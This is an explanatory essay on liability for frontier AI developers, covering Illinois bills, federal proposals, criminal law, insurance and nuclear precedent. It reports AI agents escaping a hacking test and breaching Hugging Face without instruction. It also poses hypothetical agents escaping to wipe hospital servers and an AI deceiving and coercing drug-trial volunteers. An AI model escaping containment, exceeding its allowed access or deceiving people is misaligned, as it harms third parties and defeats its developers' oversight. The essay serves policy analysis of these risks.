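| Careful | No | No | No |
| Negligent | Yes | No | No |
| Grossly negligent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reckless | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Negligence law can already discourage developers from running new tests. SB 3444 would probably discourage them more, because it would be hard to prove that a developer was reckless if it ran only the tests in its own protocol.

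#### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

SB 3444 was an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for it in April 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that she called for a federal framework instead of a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. That is a reasonable argument for states to require similar safety plans, but it doesn't explain why victims should lose their claims. Illinois could have copied California's reporting rules without protecting anyone from lawsuits.

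Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anat Lior thought it set a very low bar for developers, because it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm with AI. Weil objected that developers would give very little in exchange for nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events. The Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. PPC Land (2026) reports that even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that a final version would include sweeping relief.

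In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the bill's liability shield and that people had mistaken its silence on the subject for approval, Transformer reports. This account is hard to accept entirely, since the shield was the bill's central provision and an OpenAI spokesperson had praised the bill's approach in April.

The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed a different law, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check each year that they follow those plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for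 Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

SB 315 also has a "safe harbour", but a much narrower one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer can comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as SB 315's. This saves the developer from following two sets of rules, but it isn't protection against victims' claims.

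### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal bill that would protect developers from civil suits over mistakes their AI systems make when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and update information about how their models work and perform. Like SB 3444, the bill would not protect a reckless developer.

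Protecting developers when professionals use their models to serve clients would leave victims with more recourse than SB 3444 would, because professionals still owe their clients reasonable care and often have insurance. If a doctor carelessly accepts a model's wrong diagnosis, the patient can sue the doctor. But if the doctor was careful and the developer was not, the patient may get nothing. The protection would rarely matter in the catastrophes that SB 3444 covers, such as an agent escaping and attacking a power grid, because the model wouldn't be helping a professional serve a client.

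### Whether liability slows innovation

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that new technologies flourish where liability is limited, and that software has driven American growth partly because its makers are so hard to sue. The pattern could have other causes, since software is also cheap to copy and needs no factories, and Congress tends to protect industries it already considers valuable. Ball's more specific example is from the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability made insurance hard to afford, or even to get, for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment.

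Research on other industries suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how large the liability is. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers facing low or moderate liability costs innovated more as those costs rose, but that very high costs reduced innovation. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. A likely reason is that hospitals facing smaller claims had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

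In a later study, Galasso and Luo found evidence that favours Ball. After some jaw implants failed, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont won most of the cases, but suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patents for new implants fell sharply. None of these studies looked at AI, but a general-purpose AI model is rather like that material, because other companies use it to build products that its developer doesn't control. However, the DuPont study is a better argument for dismissing weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan proposes, than for protecting developers who were careless.

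Ball also concedes that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If so, a shield against catastrophic claims would do little to weaken safety or speed up innovation, since managers already disregard the risk of those claims. Investors and insurers might take the risk more seriously, which could make it harder for a developer to raise money.

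The claim that liability would drive developers elsewhere has even less support. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry group, told the Illinois hearing that companies might stop operating in the state if its rules differed too much from those elsewhere, Cutinello reports. Catlin is a lobbyist, and he was talking about regulation in general. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help a developer much, because a company that sells its models in Illinois can generally be sued there for harm they cause in the state. To avoid those claims, it would have to stop selling in Illinois, and even then an agent that escaped from a laboratory elsewhere could do damage in the state.

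## The case for criminal charges

A rich company can treat fines and damages as a cost of doing business. Les Leopold argues in Common Dreams that one serious prosecution could change the AI industry's behaviour almost overnight, because executives would have a "stay-out-of-jail motive" to weigh against profit. Federal hacking charges can carry up to 20 years in prison. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages* that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony.

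Supporters of strict liability want accidents to be a cost of business, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The complaint that companies will treat damages as a cost of business therefore supports criminal charges only when a company expects to pay for less than the harm it causes. That can easily happen, because victims may choose not to sue, as Hugging Face indicated it would not. Prosecutors can bring charges even if the victim doesn't sue.

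Unlike damages, a conviction condemns the company publicly, as Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, points out in Tech Policy Press. It may also allow a court to order the company to withdraw a model, or to put the company on probation and supervise its safety programme. Baker, also in Common Dreams, looks to state prosecutors because he doesn't trust the current Justice Department to act in the public interest.

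A criminal fine can cost a company less than a lawsuit. The trust for PG&E's fire victims received nearly 4,000 times as much as the company's criminal fine for the Camp Fire. Federal judges can impose larger fines, up to twice the loss a crime caused. Even so, the main things criminal charges would add to civil liability are court orders and the threat of prison for individuals.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

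Senator Josh Hawley chaired a homeland security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley's rule for AI companies was "if you break it, you pay for it". That sounds like strict liability, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes it that way. But Hawley also told the hearing that makers should be responsible when they build a product "in a reckless kind of way", which is a much narrower rule.

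Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He also saw a role for criminal law, but warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

The other senators mostly discussed regulation. Of the Democrats, Andy Kim said voluntary commitments were not enough, and Richard Blumenthal supported another of Hawley's bills, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

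By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

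The standard for developers is low for a crime. A company that "had reason to know" of a danger and lacked "reasonable safeguards" may have been only negligent. Before the bill appeared, Hawley described a narrower offence for companies that know their agents are capable of crime, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". If the bill applies the hacking law's usual penalties to developers, a mistake that now leads only to a civil suit could lead to prison.

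The bill would fit a breach like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they might be able to. The parties would argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not use the bill to punish OpenAI for the July breach.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. That is a fair objection when a customer tells an agent to hack someone, but in the Hugging Face incident the agent acted without anyone telling it to. RedState also doubts that this Congress will pass the bill.

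### Whose intent counts

Under existing law, a hacking charge over the breach would probably fail for lack of intent. Even the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers reckless damage applies only to someone who entered the computer intentionally.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at its employees. In New York Central and Hudson River Railroad v United States (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its assistant traffic manager had paid to favoured customers. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, a company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

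No OpenAI employee is known to have intended the break-in, so there is no guilty intent to attribute to the company. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that a bank's knowledge could be the sum of what its employees knew. That approach might help show that OpenAI knew of a risk, because one team had seen the message board and another had received the security alert. It wouldn't show intent, which must belong to specific employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains.

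The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating an AI system as an employee if a company controls it and benefits from what it does. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes a similar proposal, under which a court would ask whether the AI itself had the necessary intent. If it did, OpenAI would be guilty as though the company itself had hacked Hugging Face.

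The proposal has several problems. Diamantis would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, but Slabe thinks such patterns may be hard to prove. The agents also spoiled a test that OpenAI needed to be accurate, so it is hard to argue that they acted for OpenAI's benefit. A commenter on the no-fault proposal pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's isolated misconduct. Prosecutors can charge the employee instead, which they can't do with an AI agent.

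Slabe's most important objection is that the rule ignores the developer's precautions. If developers were automatically guilty of their agents' crimes, a developer that had done everything possible to contain its agent would be as guilty as one that had done nothing.

The same objection applies to punishing a dog's owner as though he had bitten the victim himself. The proposal's defence was that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, but an owner can go to prison over a dog without that comparison. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. People had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. In People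 v Knoller (2007), the California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required her to have known that she was endangering someone's life, and a trial judge later reinstated the murder conviction.

The court considered what Knoller knew without having to decide what the dogs intended. Prosecutors could treat an AI developer the same way. They would have to prove that people at the company knew about the danger and ignored it, but they wouldn't need to claim that software has a guilty mind.

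Developers are harder to convict for crimes their customers commit. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. To convict someone of helping with a crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the person meant the crime to succeed. Managers of the website Backpage were convicted after staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. By contrast, the Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial, even though officials had repeatedly warned the company that it was delivering drugs for illegal pharmacies. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, which is closer to what an AI developer usually does.

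### Offences that don't require intent

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent whenever its agent broke the law. But some offences require only recklessness or criminal negligence.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Required result | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary manslaughter (California) | Criminal negligence | Somebody dies | 4 years |
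| Reckless endangerment (New York) | Recklessness | A substantial risk of serious injury | Just under a year, or 7 years in the worst cases |
| Criminal nuisance (New York) | Knowledge or recklessness | Danger to the health or safety of a considerable number of people | 3 months |

Reckless endangerment is the most interesting of these charges for AI because prosecutors can bring it before anyone is hurt. Someone who fires a gun towards an occupied house can be guilty even if the bullet hits nobody. Similarly, a prosecutor could charge a developer that kept testing hacking agents after learning that the agents could reach the internet and attack hospitals.

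A prosecution for reckless endangerment would be difficult in practice. Everyone knows that a bullet can kill, but no AI agent has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster, so a prosecutor would need strong evidence about the risks of the particular test. The Hugging Face breach exposed code and computers, but there is no sign that it put anyone at risk of injury. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also has no general offence of reckless endangerment.

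A specific rule, like a burn ban, would be easier to enforce than nuisance law, which is less precise. For example, a law could make it an offence to test hacking agents on computers that can reach the internet. The short sentences for criminal nuisance would also add little to the civil nuisance case that California has already brought against OpenAI.

### If an agent disabled a hospital network

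Suppose a developer is testing a hacking agent, which escapes and wipes the servers of a group of hospitals. Doctors lose access to patients' records, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and four patients die. The obvious charge in California is involuntary manslaughter.

Prosecutors would first have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the attack caused at least one of the deaths, which can be difficult. In 2020 criminals disabled a hospital's computers in Düsseldorf, Germany, and a woman died after her ambulance had to take her to another city. Prosecutors investigated but couldn't establish that the delay had caused her death, because she was already very ill.

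They would then need evidence about how the developer had behaved.

| Evidence | A developer that may be guilty | A careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | A manager learned that the agent had already attacked outside computers, and let the test continue | Staff stopped the test at the first sign of an escape and resumed only after closing the route |
| Tests | The company knew its containment had failed a test and used it anyway | Independent experts had tried to break the containment and failed |
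| Safeguards | The company switched off a monitor that would have caught the attack, because alerts were slowing the work | Monitoring stayed on, and somebody could shut the agent down at any hour |

A manager who understood the danger and let the test continue could be guilty of manslaughter, and so could the company. If the careful developer's agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, neither the company nor its staff would be guilty of manslaughter, but the company might still owe damages under strict liability.

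Many real cases would fall between these two. Suppose an on-call engineer investigates an alert for an hour and wrongly decides it is harmless. That may be negligent, and the hospitals and the patients' families could sue, but an honest misjudgement is usually not a crime. From what OpenAI has disclosed, its decision to continue testing after the June alert looks more like an honest misjudgement than like Knoller's conduct, though internal messages could show otherwise.

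A jury may not convict a company even when there is evidence that it knew of a danger. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show. After an AI accident, prosecutors could likewise charge the engineer on call, because that person's mistake is the easiest to prove, and not the executives who set the schedule.

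### Why crimes without fault are usually minor

Prosecutors could avoid all these difficulties if the offence required no fault. American law has such offences, but Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined them to regulatory matters with modest penalties. In United States v Park (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, a problem he had left to his staff. He was fined $250, and he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

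When a crime carries a long sentence, courts usually assume that the legislature meant to require a guilty mind, even if the statute doesn't mention one. This is partly because it would be unfair to punish someone so severely who did nothing wrong. Slabe adds that convicting careful companies would make a conviction less of a disgrace and could discourage valuable work. Damages don't carry the same condemnation, so a careful developer can pay them without being treated as a criminal.

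In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues for an exception. He imagines an AI agent that pursues a legal goal by committing a crime, hiring people online who each do a small part without knowing its purpose. The user didn't ask for a crime, the workers didn't know about one, and the developer couldn't predict it, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook would therefore create strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

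This shows that the criminal law has a gap, but filling it may not need a new crime, because civil strict liability would compensate the victims and give the developer a reason to prevent the next accident. The case for strict criminal liability is stronger for breaches of specific safety rules, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on connected computers, because a careful developer can be sure of obeying such rules but not of preventing every accident.

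Slabe proposes a compromise based on a British law under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. An AI company would similarly be guilty if its system caused enough harm, unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. In the hospital example, prosecutors would no longer need to find out who knew what. But if the evidence about precautions were evenly balanced, the developer would be convicted, whereas in an ordinary negligence suit it would win.

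### Which charges match wildfire law

Charging a reckless or criminally negligent developer with manslaughter would apply the same law that prosecutors used against Refugio Jimenez and PG&E. If nobody dies, there is no good AI equivalent of section 452, which punishes people who recklessly burn property. A close copy would make it a crime to run an AI system while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will do serious damage, with longer sentences for worse results. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes close to this for operators, if it requires recklessness.

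The bill's rule for developers and Slabe's proposal both go further, because they could punish ordinary negligence. In California, letting a fire escape without taking every reasonable precaution is a crime, but only a misdemeanor. Treating an agent's intent as the company's, or imposing long sentences without any fault, would go well beyond wildfire law. If prison didn't require fault, John Budish could have been sent there for a campfire he had apparently managed with care.

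## When the damage is larger than the company can pay

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but it can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Its victims go partly unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent the accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one because either would take everything they have.

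Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year. A precaution costing $200 million a year that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, but would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $25 million.

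| Per year | Society | Developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result | $300 million gain | $175 million loss |

The developer declines the precaution, even though strict liability makes it legally responsible for the full $1 trillion. It may also take on work that leaves society worse off. If the project earns $300 million a year, society loses $700 million, but the developer expects to gain $250 million.

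These sums are realistic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for Covid's cost to the United States. Some AI developers belong to companies worth far more than $50 billion, but much of that value is in their share price, which would collapse after a catastrophe. A rich parent company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts rarely make shareholders, including parent companies, pay a company's debts.

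Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. If the precaution in the example cost $40 million, the developer would still refuse it under strict liability, since it would save the developer only $25 million. Under negligence the developer would take the precaution, because doing so would remove the entire $50 million it expected to pay. If the precaution cost $200 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

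*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion about the two rules when precautions cost money, not just effort. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on precautions, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt. But this hardly matters when the risk is as small as 1 in 1,000, because spending $40 million on precautions would reduce what victims could expect to collect by at most $40,000.

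### Toxic spills

Other industries offer some evidence of whether companies behave this way. American states passed their own hazardous waste cleanup laws in the 1980s and 1990s, and some states adopted strict liability, at different times. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995, adjusting for the amount and type of manufacturing there.

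Strict liability made no detectable difference to spills of halogenated solvents. In states with strict liability, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate share of the acid, ammonia and chlorine spills. Shavell's theory predicts this, since a small firm has less to lose. But the spill records rarely identified the firm responsible, so the researchers had to infer the small firms' share from the number and size of the factories in each state.

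Another difficulty is that a state may adopt strict liability because it has many spills, which would make the law look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. Austin and Alberini (2001) allowed for this in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* and found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of spills. This is probably the better estimate, though its accuracy depends on how well their model captures the states' reasons for changing the law.

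Large firms may also have avoided liability by leaving small firms the work most likely to lead to claims. In a 1990 study that Alberini and Austin discuss, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small manufacturers had multiplied in industries where workers risked long-term illness from toxic substances. The evidence from spills is more mixed. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

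### Compulsory insurance and Texas oil wells

Companies could be required to insure themselves for more than they own, but Shavell's analysis shows that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. If the insurer could check whether the developer had taken the $200 million precaution, it would lower the premium by $500 million for doing so, and the developer would take the precaution. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would stay the same whatever the developer did. The developer would then have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay for all the damage and the developer would no longer risk its own $50 billion.

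The alternative is to let only companies that could pay for the worst accident operate. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out companies whose work is worthwhile. A developer might easily afford $1 billion a year for the harm it is expected to cause, but no company keeps $1 trillion in reserve.

Texas tried compulsory cover in its oil and gas industry, where drillers sometimes went bankrupt and left the state to seal their old wells, which can leak methane and pollute groundwater. A 2001 law required every driller to have a bond or similar security. With a bond, another company promises to pay for the clean-up if the driller doesn't. It sets its price by the driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The requirement took effect as each driller renewed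 its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule would apply to them.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the effects.

| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry during the year it took effect | Roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more |
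| Abandoned wells left by departing firms, per site | 65% fewer |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per site | 25% fewer |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per drilling rig | 69% fewer |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | About 5% lower |

Almost all the extra firms that left were small. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving in a year rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it hardly changed. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for departures, because they compare the years before and after the law. But blowouts in Texas still fell by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison.

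Even with the bonds, drillers could still escape some of the cost. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that hadn't changed hands. The gap was widest when the buyer was small. Low bonds probably contribute, since Texas required only $250,000 from a driller with 100 wells, or $2,500 a well, while sealing one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000.

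The Texas results are the best evidence that requiring companies to insure can reduce accidents, and that the amount of cover matters. They are harder to apply to AI. A bond company can look up how many wells a driller has abandoned, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. Large drillers were also safer partly because they had enough to lose, but even a very large AI developer would be in the position of a small driller if the loss were $1 trillion.

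The shift of risky work to small firms may only partly apply to AI. A company with no assets can't afford to train a frontier model, but a developer could pay a small contractor to test dangerous agents, or let customers with little money run them. Shavell suggests extending liability to richer companies that can control the company causing the harm. A rule like the ARCH Act's, which holds a model's original developer liable alongside a company that retrains it, would prevent developers from avoiding liability in some of these ways.

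### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes charging developers for the catastrophe before it happens. Some accidents will be small enough for the developer to pay for but will show that it was running a much larger risk. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky new drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. Those people could sue for their injuries. The developer would also owe punitive damages for the chance that a system that behaves like that would do something far worse.

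In the running example, the developer expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion of expected harm, which leaves $950 million a year that it doesn't pay for. Suppose the same recklessness in the system has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. To make up the missing $950 million on average, the court must charge 100 times as much when that accident happens:

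$950 million ÷ 0.01 = $95 billion.

The developer has only $50 billion, so it could not pay the full amount it would owe under this remedy either. The remedy still does some good, because the developer now faces ruin from an accident ten times as likely as the catastrophe, which adds about $500 million a year to what it expects to pay. If the $200 million precaution would halve the risk of both kinds of accident, it would save the developer about $275 million, so the developer would buy it.

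That result depends on the two kinds of accident having the same causes. A developer that could cheaply prevent the smaller accidents might do only that, avoiding the lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that his remedy works best when small accidents are fairly common and the precautions against them also prevent large ones. If the smaller accident had a 1-in-10 chance each year, the award would be $9.5 billion, which the developer could pay.

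Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury thought the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the $95 billion award would fall to $9.5 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much.

American law does not currently allow such awards. States generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require extending them to careful developers. The Constitution is a harder obstacle. In State Farm v Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose own loss was $1 million, and held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, a limit of nine times that amount would allow $90 million in punitive damages, about a thousandth of what Weil's formula requires.

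The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant could have caused. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award against a company whose fraud had cost the victim only $19,000 but could have cost millions. But in Philip Morris v Williams (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be part of the lawsuit. A statute that set out the formula in advance would at least give developers fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. A legislature could also require developers to pay the money to the state as a penalty, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

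Weil would require developers to carry insurance that also covers punitive damages, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws first. The developer in the example would also need a policy for up to $95 billion.

### What insurers cover now

No insurer sells a policy anywhere near that size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though some of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. The whole American property and casualty insurance industry has capital of roughly $1 trillion, and it needs that money for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else it insures.

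Most of the AI insurance that companies can buy covers smaller, more ordinary failures. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than their sellers promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, arranges policies that cover businesses for up to $50 million if their AI agents make costly mistakes, and it tests the agents first. Such policies could make everyday products safer, much as bonds made Texas wells safer.

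Some insurers are excluding harm caused by AI from their standard policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. A business that relies on its ordinary liability policy may therefore have no cover if its AI agent damages a customer's systems.

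Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one big claim. If a fire destroys a factory, factories elsewhere are unaffected, so premiums from all of them can cover the loss. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and if it has a flaw, all of them could make claims in the same week.

Congress has stepped in when insurers refused to cover a risk of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers began to exclude terrorism. A 2002 law made them offer cover again, with the government paying most of the cost above a certain level. The programme now limits total payments to $100 billion a year. However, the government charges nothing in advance for this guarantee. A similar guarantee for AI developers would protect victims but give the developers no reason to be careful.

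### How nuclear law divides the cost

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring a catastrophe that could ruin the company responsible. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the total.

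Reactor owners have since replaced the government's share. If a large reactor had an accident today, the money would come in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurance that the operator must buy for the site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, up to $166 million for each reactor | Almost $16 billion |
| Above the cap | Nobody has to pay, but Congress has promised to consider further compensation | Not fixed |

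The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor per year, and they have never had to pay it. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

The Act also channels liability to the operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, victims can still sue the supplier, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover the claim. Suppliers don't each have to buy insurance against the same accident, and victims don't have to work out which company can pay. But the supplier also has less reason to check its valves. If the nuclear regulator formally declares that an accident is sufficiently serious, the defendants lose most of their usual defences, and liability becomes strict in practice.

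For a medium-sized disaster, the arrangement works much better than ordinary tort law. If a utility worth $3 billion did $10 billion of damage, its victims could recover all of it instead of less than a third. After a very large disaster, the cap leaves victims with far less than they lost. Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since the Fukushima accident of 2011, several times the American limit. The Japanese operator's liability had no cap, but the company couldn't pay, so the government had to supply the money.

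The cap can also weaken incentives. If the law had capped liability at $16 billion in the running example, the AI developer's expected payment would have fallen from $50 million a year to $16 million. Such a cap would make a company judgment-proof for damage above that amount, even if it could afford to pay more.

### Trout's plan for AI

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). Developers' liability would be strict, capped, and exclusive, so victims could not claim from anyone else. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

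The three features depend on each other. Under strict liability, the insurer doesn't have to predict what a jury will consider careless. The cap lets it know the most it could have to pay, and with exclusive liability it doesn't have to guess how a court will divide the damages among developers, cloud companies and customers. The drawback is that victims of the worst accidents are not fully compensated, and a careless customer escapes liability.

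Nuclear law places the burden on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. Trout places it on the AI developer, which is often more like the designer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, is both designer and operator. But if a water company downloads a model and lets it control a treatment plant, the water company would bear the burden under the nuclear precedent.

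Trout hopes insurers will act as private regulators. They could inspect developers, refuse to cover dangerous projects, charge less for safer ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Insurers in other industries have done all of these things, but not reliably. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to hide information and treat compliance as a formality.

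He therefore recommends requiring only the few largest developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. Ideally a single specialist insurer would cover them all, perhaps a mutual owned jointly by the developers. It wouldn't need to undercut competitors, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for, since all the developers would be its customers. He would not let a developer satisfy the rule with an insurer that it alone owned, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

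A single insurer could see every developer's near misses, which no insurer or regulator can do now. But it could also keep a new developer out of the market by refusing cover, and a mutual run by the existing companies would have a commercial reason to do so. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from a law that made insurance compulsory, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

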